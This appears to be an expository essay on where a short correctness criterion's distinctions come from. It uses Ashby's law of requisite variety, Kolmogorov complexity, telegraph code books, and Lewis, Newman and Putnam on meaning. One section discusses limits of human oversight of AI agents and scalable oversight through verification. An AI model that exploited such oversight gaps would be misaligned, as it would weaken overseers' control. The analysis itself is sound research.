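# Where a short correctness criterion gets its distinctions: the text, the human reader or the AI system

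## How a short criterion sorts outcomes, and why its source matters

A correctness criterion is a text that someone uses to divide outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It may be a formula, as when a mathematician states exactly what a proof has to establish, or a few words of ordinary language, as in a park rule or an instruction to a household robot. An outcome is anything the criterion is used to judge, such as a state of the world, an answer, a proof or an action. Most criteria are very short compared with the range of outcomes they cover. Logicians and legal scholars study how so few words can separate so many cases, and the question has become a practical one for people who supervise AI systems by telling them what counts as a good result.

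Suppose a tenant tells a cleaning robot to leave the room tidy, and only three facts about the room matter to anyone: whether the floor is clear, whether the papers on the desk are stacked, and whether the bin is empty. The criterion is the single word "tidy", and the three facts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. The tenant, who works at the desk, calls the room tidy when the floor is clear and the papers are stacked, and does not care about the bin. The landlord, who worries about mice, calls it tidy when the floor is clear and the bin is empty, and does not care about the papers.

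| Floor clear | Papers stacked | Bin empty | Tenant | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | reject | reject |
| no | no | yes | reject | reject |
| no | yes | no | reject | reject |
| no | yes | yes | reject | reject |
| yes | no | no | reject | reject |
| yes | no | yes | reject | **accept** |
| yes | yes | no | **accept** | reject |
| yes | yes | yes | accept | accept |

Each of the last two columns is a sorting, the division of outcomes that results when somebody applies the criterion. Each of the eight outcomes can receive either verdict, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible sortings, including one that accepts every room and one that accepts only rooms with a full bin. The tenant and the landlord read the same word but produced different sortings, so the difference must come from something other than the word. The word may still have influenced both sortings, because they agree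 on six of the eight outcomes, while two sortings picked by tossing coins would agree on four on average.

A distinction is a difference between two outcomes that changes the verdict. When the floor is clear, the state of the bin changes the landlord's verdict but not the tenant's.

A yes-or-no verdict on one room takes one bit. The whole sorting consists of eight verdicts, so conveying an arbitrary sorting to a listener with no idea what to expect takes 8 bits. With twenty yes-or-no facts there are 1,048,576 outcomes, and an arbitrary sorting takes that many bits, or about 131 kilobytes, while the verdict on any one outcome still takes one bit. Sortings that people care about have patterns, which can be described briefly, though how briefly depends on what the listener already knows. A person who can reliably judge every room on sight may still be unable to write the sorting down.

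The tenant could write "The floor is clear and the papers are stacked", which settles the quarrel with the landlord about the bin. But it leaves open whether a floor is clear with one sock under the bed, or whether two piles count as a stack. "Clear" and "stacked" are now the primitive terms, the words that a criterion uses but does not define. The tenant can define them too, using other words, and the process stops only at words that the reader can already apply.

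Grounding ties a primitive term to the things it applies to. The tenant's grounding is a lifetime spent in rooms. A simple robot's may be one line of code that counts the objects in a camera image, and an AI model's is whatever it has picked up from text and pictures. The interpreter is the person, program (together with its library of definitions) or AI model that turns the text into verdicts. The sorting a criterion's writer had in mind (the intended reading) may differ from the one that standard definitions of the words yield (the literal reading). In that case, the interpreter's grounding determines whether the verdicts match the intended reading, the literal reading or neither.

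### Variety and the law of requisite variety

In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, the number of cases to sort is called variety. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) defines it as the number of distinguishable elements in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. The room has 8 states, a variety of 3 bits, and those states can be sorted in 256 ways, a variety of 8 bits.

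The word "distinguishable" matters here because variety depends on the observer. Ashby's example is a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close up can distinguish 64 signals, but one too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. Likewise, if the camera on the robot in the room cannot see into the bin, the robot can distinguish only four outcomes, which allow 16 possible sortings. These include the tenant's sorting but not the landlord's, however the instruction is worded.

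Some conceivable cases may also never occur. British traffic lights have three lamps and so eight conceivable combinations, but they use only four. Ashby called such a reduction a constraint. Suppose that on each pass the robot either empties the bin and stacks the papers or does neither. Then only four of the eight rooms occur, and the tenant and the landlord agree on all four. They could live with the robot for years and believe that they meant the same thing by "tidy". A new robot that did the two jobs separately would produce rooms they disagree about.

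Ashby treated an everyday term as a way of sorting outcomes. A mouse that a cat has chased may end up in any of a long list of states. It may have one ear or two, a higher or lower temperature, or be in four pieces. He took "living mouse" to mean a subset of those states that "we decide" on for reasons of practice and convenience. This gives survival an exact meaning, which comes from the people who use the words.

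Ashby's best-known result concerns regulation, which means keeping outcomes inside such a subset despite disturbances. For example, a thermostat that keeps a water bath between 36°C and 37°C is a regulator, and cold draughts and added water are disturbances. Ashby described the general case as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturber picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. He assumed that no column contains the same outcome twice, so if the regulator always picks the same column, each disturbance produces a different outcome.

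Take nine rows and three columns, and let the regulator try to get the same outcome every time. It finds that outcome in some column of the first row. In the second row it has to switch columns, since the first column cannot contain the outcome again, and in the third row it has to switch once more. By the fourth row it has used up all three columns, and a second outcome has to come in. No outcome can last for more than three rows, so nine rows need at least three outcomes. In general:

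*variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances ÷ variety of the regulator's responses*

This is the law of requisite variety. When variety is measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction, and the case above becomes 3.17 − 1.58 = 1.58, allowing for rounding. As Ashby insisted, the law does not depend on experiment. It is a fact about which arrangements a rectangular table allows, so no new device can overturn it.

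The law is often stated in a stronger form. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) says that a controller must have as much variety as the thing it controls, so ten states require enough variety to respond to each of the ten. This is true when each state needs its own response and only one outcome is acceptable. If three outcomes are acceptable, three responses may be enough for nine disturbances, as long as the table has acceptable outcomes in the right places. Ashby also relaxed the assumption about columns. If up to *k* disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response, the minimum falls by a factor of *k*. How much variety a regulator needs therefore depends on the criterion, which affects both how many outcomes are acceptable and how many differences between disturbances the regulator can safely ignore.

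The law does not determine which outcomes should remain. Ashby noted that a good regulator must keep the variable within limits that are both close and desired, and he had a separate controller, whom the regulator obeys, choose the target. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome, whatever the disturber does. Ashby's smallest game has three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*, so the controller needs only 1.58 bits to name the target. So few bits are enough because the controller and the regulator both have the table and already know what the letters stand for.

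### Where the question comes from

Several writers on AI have turned the law into an argument about oversight. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) put it most bluntly in *The CASE Framework*, a preprint on how companies should govern AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human intervention). They argue that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, the tools they can use and their autonomy, while human cognitive variety is fixed, so unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially". They assume that human variety is fixed, and their conclusion also requires that the added behaviours call for different responses.

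Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, are more careful. They count requisite variety as one of four requirements for control. The others are the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and sufficient alignment between the goals of the parts. They also hold that only what a system will actually do counts towards the law of requisite variety, not everything it could do. In their example, a person overseeing an assembly process too complex for them may freeze and do nothing, and anyone could have predicted this failure from the set-up.

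The idea predates the current generation of agents. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) listed the law among results from control theory that bear on whether people can control advanced AI at all, and quoted a warning that even a sufficient range of responses does not guarantee effective regulation, "let alone ethical regulation". *The Queen's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, connects the law with fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems. A reader asked how the law implies those limits and suggested the natural reading, in which the human is the regulator and the AI system is the disturber. On that reading, if the system has 1,000 moves that each need a different answer and the human has 10 answers, the human cannot reduce the number of different results below 100.

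One reply is that an overseer does not have to match the system at every step, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A person who tries the primes in order needs 24 divisions to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but only one multiplication to check the answer, 89 and 97. Some research on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, builds on this asymmetry. *The Queen's Dilemma* describes the practice as constraining AI systems to outputs that people can effectively verify. It adds that this constraint has a drawback, because it rules out some plans and the pressure to perform well on the task works against it.

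Where it works, the reply makes each verdict easier to reach, but it assumes that someone has already said what a correct answer is. For the factors of 8,633, one short clause was enough to say this, and any calculator will apply it the same way. In Ashby's terms, the hope is that a person with little variety can act as the controller, state the target, and leave the rest to a regulator with a great deal of variety. Chin and colleagues define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states, so stating a goal gives the regulator a division of outcomes into desired and not desired. With a one-sentence criterion, this seems to take almost no effort.

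The tidy room example gives a reason to doubt this. Specifying an arbitrary sorting of the eight rooms into two groups takes 8 bits, yet the tenant appears to do it with a single word. Either the word really is enough to specify the sorting, or the interpreter already held most of the sorting and the word only pointed to it. In the second case, the distinctions came earlier, from upbringing, programming or training, and the person who states the criterion may not know which distinctions they are relying on.

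### Possible sources of the distinctions

The text is one possible source of the distinctions. Replacing "tidy" with "warm" would make both columns of the table useless, so the word contributes something, and a longer text can contribute more. If the text supplied all the distinctions, an overseer could inspect them by reading it, and two competent interpreters could not disagree.

The human reader is another possible source of the distinctions. If the landlord replaces the tenant as reader, two verdicts change even though the text doesn't. If people supply most of the distinctions, a short criterion works as long as the person applying it can tell the relevant outcomes apart. Every judgment then requires human effort again, and the argument from requisite variety applies again.

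The distinctions can also come from the AI system. When the robot decides whether the room is tidy, its code or training determines whether a sock under the bed matters. The remedies that Telukunta and colleagues propose for the shortage of human variety partly shift such decisions to the system, through automated triage, summaries and AI-assisted supervision. If a summary leaves out the bin, the bin no longer affects whether the room counts as tidy, whatever the tenant or the landlord would have said. An overseer who relies on the system's own interpretation of the criterion saves a great deal of work but loses an independent standard for judging the system. Replacing the system could also change which rooms count as tidy, even if the wording of the criterion stays the same.

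The last candidate is the shared language and world that all the others draw on. The tenant, the landlord and the robot's designers learned "tidy" from overlapping examples, which may be why the two readers agree on six rows. Many rooms that would be hard to classify also never occur in practice. On this view, each user can draw the distinctions with little effort because a whole community has already worked them out. An overseer could rely on them where speakers already agree, but would get little help from them with a room in a state that nobody has yet had to describe.

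## A prisoner's short message and the code needed to read it

Ashby used a story about two prisoners of war to show that the information in a message depends on more than its words. Two enemy countries each capture a soldier, and each soldier's wife later receives the words "I am well". Country A lets its prisoner choose between "I am well", "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill". Country B allows only "I am well", which there means no more than "I am alive". Either wife might also have received no message.

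Ashby gave no figures, but they can be calculated from his measure of variety. The wife of the man in country A could have received any of three messages or none, so the message she received carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The other wife could have received one message or none, so hers carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If both women had known that a message would arrive, the first would have carried log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and the second 0 bits, because the second wife would have known its content without opening it.

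This count treats every possibility alike, however likely it is. The mathematician Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, called it the combinatorial approach and stressed that it does not depend on assumptions about probability. The more familiar probabilistic measure can give a different figure for the same letter. If the first wife had thought there was an even chance of reading "I am well", the letter would carry 1 bit by that measure. Both figures depend on what else could have arrived, which the letter does not state.

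The wives also need the list to draw the right conclusion. A woman who wrongly believes that her husband is in country A will conclude that he is healthy, when he may be seriously ill in country B. If she does not know which country holds him, she can conclude only that he is alive.

Variety also depends on what the observer can distinguish, as it did with the distant semaphore. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, while his wife can distinguish their sex but not their breed. The farmer sees 3 bits of variety in a box of chicks and his wife sees 1 bit. Together they see 4 bits, or 16 classes, in the same box.

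Another prisoner in Ashby's book may receive a cup of coffee from his wife but no message. The warder suspects that the couple agreed on a code before the arrest, in which sugar, for instance, might mean that the police have caught a confederate. He does not know the code, so he removes the choices it could use. He sweetens the coffee heavily, tells the prisoner that he has done so, and takes away the spoon. The cup then carries no information, because only one kind of cup can arrive. Without the warder's interference, one lump of sugar could have carried the news, but only if the couple had agreed on its meaning beforehand.

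### Telegraph code books

Businesses once bought printed agreements of this kind. The computer scientist Bellovin recounts in *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension* that a twenty-word transatlantic telegram cost $100 in 1866, and that publishers responded with code books that replaced whole sentences with single words. In a travellers' code of 1896, GULLIBLE stood for "Baggage seized by the Customs". A firm of mining stockbrokers issued its own book in 1910, in which REVERE stood for a 31-word sentence explaining that the wires had been down, that the customer's telegram had come too late for that day's business, and that the firm would try to carry out the order the next day.

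How much a code word can convey depends on the number of entries in the code book. The Acme code of 1923 had 100,000 entries, each with a five-letter code word, so a code word carried 16.6 bits whether its entry was three words long or thirty. Most of the text the recipient read came from the code book, which he had bought before the message arrived.

Some code books let their users combine entries. *The Robinson Telegraphic Cipher*, an 1897 book for dealers in grain and provisions, gives the example "Abdicate, Achieve, March", which means "Buy 250 barrels of mess pork, March delivery". The book has four opening words for mess pork (for buy, sell, have bought and have sold) and 27 words for quantities in barrels. With the names of the twelve months, that makes 43 words, which can be combined into 4 × 27 × 12 = 1,296 different messages. Robinson printed the additions to his revised edition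 in italics and told readers to use them only with correspondents who owned that edition.

Even with the right edition, the code book was only part of what the recipient needed to interpret a message. Bellovin notes that in one book JYGUL could mean 41 cases, 41 bales or 41 ounces, and presumably the recipient knew which from the business at hand.

*Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1894, arose from a telegram in which an error caused a code word to be read as ordinary English. Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, had a private code with his agent in Kansas. In June 1887 he sent a telegram containing the words "bay all kinds quo", which meant that he had bought all kinds of wool, 500,000 pounds of it. A telegraph operator took down one dot too many, and "bay" arrived as "buy". The agent read "buy" as English and the rest as code. He bought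 about 300,000 pounds of wool, and Primrose lost more than $20,000.

The Court held that if a company cannot learn from a coded message or any other source what is at stake, the sender can recover only the price of sending it, which in this case was $1.15. The operators had handled every letter of the text, but they could not have known that $20,000 depended on one of them.

### Counting the sortings within reach

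A criterion resembles a code word whose entry is a sorting. The resemblance leads to a simple limit on what short criteria can do.

Just as the eight rooms allowed 2^8 sortings, *N* outcomes allow 2^*N*. If the interpreter is fixed, the same text always produces the same sorting. There are 2^*L* texts of *L* bits, since each bit is a zero or a one. Each text produces one sorting, or none if it is gibberish, and different texts may produce the same sorting. Texts of *L* bits can therefore select among at most 2^*L* sortings.

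This example uses 1,000 outcomes and a text of 100 bits, a fair figure for one sentence. A computer normally stores a character in eight bits, but fewer are needed when the reader can guess much of what comes next. Kolmogorov reported tests at Moscow State University in which people guessed how literary texts continued. The tests gave upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character for readers who already knew the language and style. At those rates, 100 bits is a sentence of about 70 to 110 characters.

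There are 2^1000 ways to sort the 1,000 outcomes, or about 10^301. The texts can express at most 2^100 of them, or about 10^30. For every sorting that a text of that length can express, there are about 10^271 others that none can.

Allowing some mistakes does not change the result much. Suppose a text succeeds if its sorting gives the right verdict on at least 900 of the 1,000 outcomes. Each sorting agrees that closely with at most 2^469 sortings, including itself. All the texts together therefore succeed for at most 2^569 sortings, or one in 2^431 of all possible sortings.

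The sortings that a short text can specify depend on its interpreter. Before the Battle of Trafalgar, as Bellovin tells it, Nelson wanted to signal that England "confides" that every man will do his duty. The signal book had no entry for "confides", but it had one for "expects", and Nelson accepted the change. A person who states a criterion to a reader with a fixed vocabulary may have to make the same kind of compromise, perhaps without anyone to point it out.

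The counting argument does not show that any particular sorting is complex, or even that a short text cannot produce it. For any sorting, somebody could build an interpreter that produces it from the single digit 1. People also don't choose their criteria at random, so the sortings they want may be among the few that a short text can express. Determining whether they are requires a measure that applies to individual sortings.

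### Description length

Put the outcomes in an agreed order and write 1 for each that the sorting accepts and 0 for each that it rejects. A sorting of 1,000 outcomes becomes a row of 1,000 digits. Its description length is the number of bits in the shortest text that specifies this row in a given language. In the usual definition the language is that of a universal machine *U*, one that can run any program, and the text is a program *p* that makes *U* print the row *s*:

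*K(s) = the smallest length of p such that U(p) = s*

Mathematicians call this quantity Kolmogorov complexity. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) repeats a standard example, the row 010101..., which a program can describe as *n* repetitions of "01". The description grows only as fast as the number of digits in *n*. An irregular row may have no description much shorter than itself. Most rows are like this, by the same counting argument as before. There are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand rows of 1,000 digits can have a description that saves more than ten bits.

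Kolmogorov also defined a conditional description length, *K(y | x)*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when the machine already has *x*. The telegram GULLIBLE is a short description of the sentence about the baggage, but only for somebody who has the book.

Two inequalities now connect a criterion with its interpreter. To print the sorting, a program can contain a description of the interpreter, followed by the text of the criterion, followed by a few fixed instructions to apply the first to the second for each outcome in turn. That program may not be the shortest one, but the shortest cannot be longer. So, for an agreed list of outcomes:

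*K(sorting) ≤ K(interpreter) + length of text + a constant*

The constant covers the fixed instructions and the list. (This form assumes programs that mark their own end. Otherwise the machine needs a few more bits to find where the interpreter stops and the text begins.) If the machine already has the interpreter, the program can leave its description out:

*K(sorting | interpreter) ≤ length of text + a constant*

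Suppose the shortest description of some sorting takes a million bits and a 100-bit criterion produces it. By the first inequality, the interpreter must have a description length of at least 999,900 bits, minus the constant. In this case, the interpreter literally held most of the sorting before anybody stated the criterion.

The inequality holds in only one direction. A large interpreter can apply a simple criterion, so its size alone is no evidence that the sorting needed a large interpreter. For example, an AI model with a billion 16-bit parameters can be described in at most 16 billion bits plus the program that runs it. If a user tells the model to accept even numbers and reject odd ones, the sorting is as simple as it would be on a pocket calculator.

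### Why one sentence is too short for the invariance theorem

Description length depends on the language. The main reassurance on this point is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. For any two universal languages *U* and *V* there is a number *c* such that, for every row *x*,

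*|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c*

The number *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*.

The proof can be illustrated with Python and LISP, the languages *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses as its example. Let *c*₁ be the length in bits of a Python program that can run any LISP program. Putting that program in front of the shortest LISP program that prints *x* gives a Python program that prints *x* and is only *c*₁ bits longer, so *K* in Python is at most *K* in LISP plus *c*₁. Similarly, a Python interpreter written in LISP, with length *c*₂, shows that *K* in LISP is at most *K* in Python plus *c*₂. The larger of *c*₁ and *c*₂ serves as *c*.

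The constant *c* hardly matters for long texts. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of language to give estimates that differed by hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* almost uniquely defined. He also thought it meaningless to ask how much information the row 0110 gives about the row 1100. A one-sentence criterion is much closer in size to 0110 than to the novel. If *c* is 500 bits, it is negligible for a text of three million bits but five times the length of a 100-bit sentence.

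There is also no general limit on how large *c* can be. Start with a universal language *U* and an irregular row *s* of 1,000 digits whose shortest description in *U* takes about 1,000 bits. Define a new language *V* that prints *s* if a program begins with 1, and runs the rest of the program in *U* if it begins with 0. *V* can run any *U* program with one extra digit added, so it is universal too. But the shortest description of *s* in *V* is 1 bit long. The theorem still holds, because the constant for this pair of languages is at least about 999.

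*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a construction of this kind, which amounts to giving *U* a code book with a single entry. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on measuring the complexity of short sequences, calls the dependence on the machine "a fundamental problem" for such sequences, because for any sequence, some machine makes it as simple as possible.

The obvious remedy is to allow only natural description languages, without special entries. Kolmogorov considered fixing the details to remove the constant, but doubted that anyone could do so "without explicit arbitrariness". Anyone who calls a one-sentence criterion simple therefore has to name the language in which it is simple, since an author who can choose the vocabulary can make almost any criterion short. Large differences in length do survive a change of ordinary language. For example, if the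 shortest Python description of a sorting takes a billion bits, the shortest LISP description will take far more than a hundred.

### Many distinctions from a small interpreter

A criterion can separate a vast number of outcomes without having a vast amount of content behind it. One example is "divides *M*", which accepts every whole number that divides a given whole number *M* without remainder and rejects all the others. An interpreter needs only a few lines of code to apply it. To test a number *n*, it subtracts *n* from *M* repeatedly until less than *n* is left, and accepts *n* if nothing is left. With *M* = 12, the criterion accepts 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 and rejects infinitely many other numbers, so it draws infinitely many distinctions.

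Two criteria can make the same number of distinctions but need descriptions of very different lengths. Among the numbers from 1 to 1,000, exactly 24 divide 360. The criterion "divides 360" accepts those and rejects the other 976, so it separates 24 × 976 = 23,424 pairs of numbers. Accepting 24 numbers drawn at random from the same thousand separates just as many pairs. But there are about 2^160 ways to draw 24 numbers from 1,000, so specifying which ones were drawn generally takes about 160 bits, even for a listener who knows that there are 24. To identify the divisors, a listener who can already divide needs only the number 360, which takes nine binary digits.

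Description length measures how much somebody must specify but not how long the interpreter must then compute, so even a small interpreter may need an enormous amount of work to reach a verdict. Kolmogorov named this as a disadvantage of his measure, since a very short program may produce its result only after a computation of "thoroughly unreal duration". For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a short program could in principle apply the criterion "White can force a win from here" to any position by trying every continuation. Nobody has been able to finish that search from the opening position.

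The tenant's word "tidy" seems different from "divides 360". A mug belongs on the desk but not on the pillow. A half-finished jigsaw may be fine on the table, while the same pieces on the floor are a mess. To handle such cases, an interpreter apparently needs information about what hundreds of kinds of object are for, and nobody has written a few lines of code that match the tenant's judgments across ordinary rooms.

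This is evidence, but not proof, that the interpreter has to be large. The binary digits of π look as irregular as coin tosses, but a short program can print any number of them. Finding a working program proves that a description of that length exists, but failing to find one proves very little. Kolmogorov pointed out that no general procedure can compute his measure, so no routine test can settle whether "tidy" needs a large interpreter.

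There is some evidence about the conditional length, however. Ashby observed that learning is possible only where there is constraint, meaning that some combinations do not occur. If any number could follow any letter, nobody could learn which number goes with which letter. Likewise, if the sorting of rooms into tidy and untidy were arbitrary, a child would have to hear the verdict on every possible room. But children learn the word "tidy" from a limited number of rooms and apply it to new ones largely as their parents would. So the sorting must have a fairly short description for someone who already has a child's eyes, memory and experience of mugs and floors. This does not show how long the description would be for a machine that starts without them.

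## A theory with one axiom and a theory with no fixed meanings

The philosopher David Lewis, who was trying to explain what makes something a law of nature, was also troubled by how easily a well-chosen vocabulary shortens a text. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he pointed out that a single axiom, "everything is F", can express the whole truth about the universe if F is a suitable word. All the distinctions then come from the meaning of that word. The mathematician Max Newman had described the opposite extreme in 1928, a theory whose words have no fixed meanings. Such a theory is true of almost anything, because the text has to make its distinctions without any help from meanings.

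### One axiom for everything

Lewis wanted to separate laws from accidents. If every coin in a certain pocket is silver and every piece of copper conducts electricity, neither regularity has exceptions, but only the one about copper looks like a law. Following John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey, Lewis judged regularities together, as parts of a system of truths about the world. The best system is the one that best balances simple axioms against the amount of information it gives. A list of every fact would be very informative but far too long, while "copper is copper" is short but uninformative. A law is a regularity that belongs to the best system. The regularity about the coins doesn't belong, because including it would make the axioms longer and add very little information.

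The account needs a measure of simplicity, and simplicity depends on the words available. For any system S, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that applies to everything in the possible worlds where S holds and to nothing in the others. Then "everything is F" is true in exactly the worlds where S is true. If S holds only in the actual world, this one short axiom rules out every other world. There is then no trade-off between information and simplicity, so the best system contains every truth, and the regularity about the coins becomes a law along with the one about copper.

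The eight rooms show the same thing on a small scale. Let F apply to everything in a room with a clear floor and stacked papers, and to nothing in any other room. The same mug is then F in one room and not F in another. "Everything here is F" now matches the tenant's verdict on all eight rooms. If F depends on the empty bin instead of the papers, the same sentence matches the landlord's verdict. As long as every room contains at least one thing, each of the 256 possible sortings results from some choice of F. The sentence doesn't determine which sorting to use, and nobody can tell whether the mug is F without first judging the room by some other standard.

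Lewis counted everything that the axiom strictly implies, meaning everything that is true in all the possible worlds where the axiom is true. Very little of this follows by formal logic. For instance, no series of formal steps leads from "everything is F" to "copper conducts electricity". Lewis considered counting only what people can derive in some formal calculus, but doubted that this would solve the problem by itself. A made-up word shows why. Let "pilver" apply to silver things in the pocket and to everything outside it. "Every coin is pilver" then expresses the accident that every coin in the pocket is silver, in as few words as a law needs.

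### Restricting the vocabulary

Lewis's remedy was to restrict the primitive terms. The axioms of a candidate system may refer only to what he called perfectly natural properties.

In his usage, a property is any class of actual or possible things, however miscellaneous. Such properties are far too plentiful to explain why some things resemble each other. Three objects, for example, form 2^3 = 8 classes. Any two of the objects are both in two of these classes, both outside another two, and separated by the remaining four. By this count, two matching marbles have no more in common than a marble and a train. Adding more objects changes the numbers, but they are still the same for every pair.

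Natural properties are the small minority that make things resemble each other and affect what they can cause. Lewis looked to physics for the perfectly natural ones, such as mass and charge. The rest are natural to some degree. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) ranks the class of silver things highest, followed by metal things, green things and "grue" things. "Grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Lewis still counted all four classes among an elite, compared with the countless classes of miscellaneous things. F is less natural than any of the four, because it applies to stars, mugs and electrons that have nothing in common except the world they exist in.

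Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose one description language without being arbitrary. Lewis in effect replied that nature already fixes a vocabulary. His scale of naturalness is itself a kind of description length. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that a property's degree of naturalness is the length of its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms.

This gives the length of a criterion a fixed meaning, but it makes nearly every everyday criterion extremely long. Lewis accepted that long chains of definition separate cats, pencils and puddles from the properties of physics. A definition of "tidy" in terms of mass and charge would also have to define mugs, floors and paper. The tenant's sentence about the floor and the papers is short in English, but English is very different from the vocabulary Lewis wanted for the laws of nature.

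His remedy also leaves open what makes a property natural. Fisher (2022) sets out three options in *Naturalness, Arbitrariness, and Serious Ontology*. It may be a brute fact that some classes are natural and others are not. The members of a natural class may share a universal, a single entity that is wholly present in each of them. Or they may have exactly similar tropes, which are particular instances of a quality, such as the whiteness of a particular mug. The first option adds no new entities, but it doesn't explain why some classes are natural and others are not, which is what a sceptic wants explained.

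Plate (2016), in *Logically Simple Properties and Relations*, thinks Lewis can be accused of relying on something obscure because he leaves naturalness unexplained. Plate would have the axioms use logically simple properties instead, which he defines using notions such as negation, conjunction and a state of affairs. His approach requires readers to accept that there are an enormous number of states of affairs.

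Other philosophers have kept Lewis's account of laws and dropped natural properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (Meacham and Eddon 2015) compares several such versions and extends the approach to Lewis's theories of causation and reference. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender defended a well-known version in 2009. They accept that simplicity depends on vocabulary and make laws depend on vocabulary too. Each choice of basic kinds has its own best system and its own laws, so a biologist can have laws about predators without defining "predator" in terms of quarks.

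The problem becomes clear when somebody chooses F as the basic vocabulary. Relative to that choice, "everything is F" is a law, and so is every regularity it implies. Cohen and Callender can answer that nobody has any use for such a vocabulary. But then human interests exclude F, and two groups with different interests could have different laws without either being mistaken. Any version without natural properties needs something else to exclude F, and whatever excludes it helps determine which theories count as short.

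### Newman's objection

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's argument in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people know only the structure of the world outside their own experience. Newman compared such knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

Newman defined "same structure" precisely. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that the first system's relation holds between two members exactly when the second system's relation holds between their partners. His example was a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although a line on paper is nothing like knowing someone.

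On this definition, Russell's view was that there is some relation that gives the external world a certain structure, and that people know nothing else about this relation. Newman objected that such a relation exists for any collection with the right number of members.

In the logic that Russell used, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so the claim "some relation orders these blocks" is true of any three blocks. A red, a green and a blue block form 3 × 3 = 9 ordered pairs, so there are 2^9 = 512 relations among them. Exactly six of these put the blocks in order from first to last, one for each way of listing three things. One of the six consists of the pairs (red, green), (red, blue) and (green, blue). This relation exists whether the blocks form a tower, lie in three different cities or all weigh the same.

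A claim of this kind can be false only if the number of things is wrong. "Some relation pairs each block with exactly one other" is false of three blocks, because one is always left over, but true of any four. However, "The relation *heavier than* orders them" is false of three blocks if two of them weigh the same. "Heavier than" already has a meaning, so the sentence's truth depends on what the blocks are like.

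Russell accepted the criticism in a letter to Newman of April 1928, as Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, recounts. (The letter has its own small controversy: Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed text lacks a crucial "not".)

Newman considered a possible defence of Russell, that a mere list of pairs is not a real relation, or not an important one. In a passage that Grattan-Guinness quotes, Newman objected that importance would then have to be among the "prime unanalysable qualities of the constituents of the world", which he thought absurd. Fifty-five years later, Lewis was willing to treat naturalness as primitive, which comes close to the view that Newman dismissed.

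The objection is weaker against a theory that keeps the meanings of some of its words. Philosophers often discuss it in connection with the Ramsey sentence of a scientific theory, which replaces theoretical terms such as "electron" with "some property" but keeps the words for observable things. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) treats it as a confusion to think that such a sentence states only how many things there are. For example, "some relation orders the blocks, and each block is heavier than any that comes later" is true only if the three weights differ, because "heavier" has kept its meaning. The objection removes only what the theory was supposed to add through its other terms.

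Restricting which relations count may not restore the lost content. Dewar (2017) argues in *Ramsey equivalence* that even with such a restriction, the Ramsey sentence is a poor candidate for a theory's structural content.

### Putnam's permutations

Newman deliberately leaves the relation open in his examples by writing "some relation". Hilary Putnam argued from 1976 onwards that the referents of ordinary words are no less open if the only constraint on them is that the sentences containing those words are true.

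The same three blocks can illustrate the argument. The red block rests on the green one, which rests on the blue one. The red and green blocks are wooden and the blue one is metal. A short theory describes them: "A rests on B. B rests on C. A and B are wooden. C is not wooden." We then replace red with green, green with blue, and blue with red wherever a block is among the things a word refers to. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation.

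| Word | Ordinary referent | Referent after the permutation |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | red | green |
| "B" | green | blue |
| "C" | blue | red |
| "wooden" | red, green | green, blue |
| "rests on" | (red, green), (green, blue) | (green, blue), (blue, red) |

"A rests on B" was true because (red, green) was among the pairs for "rests on". It is still true because "A" and "B" now refer to green and blue, and (green, blue) is among the new pairs. "C is not wooden" is true because "C" refers to the red block, which no longer counts as "wooden". The truth of a sentence with "not", "and" or "or" depends on the truth of its parts, and "every block" covers the same three blocks as before. So every sentence in this vocabulary, however long, keeps its truth value.

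Three blocks have six permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place, so at least six interpretations make the theory true. A hundred objects have about 10^158 permutations.

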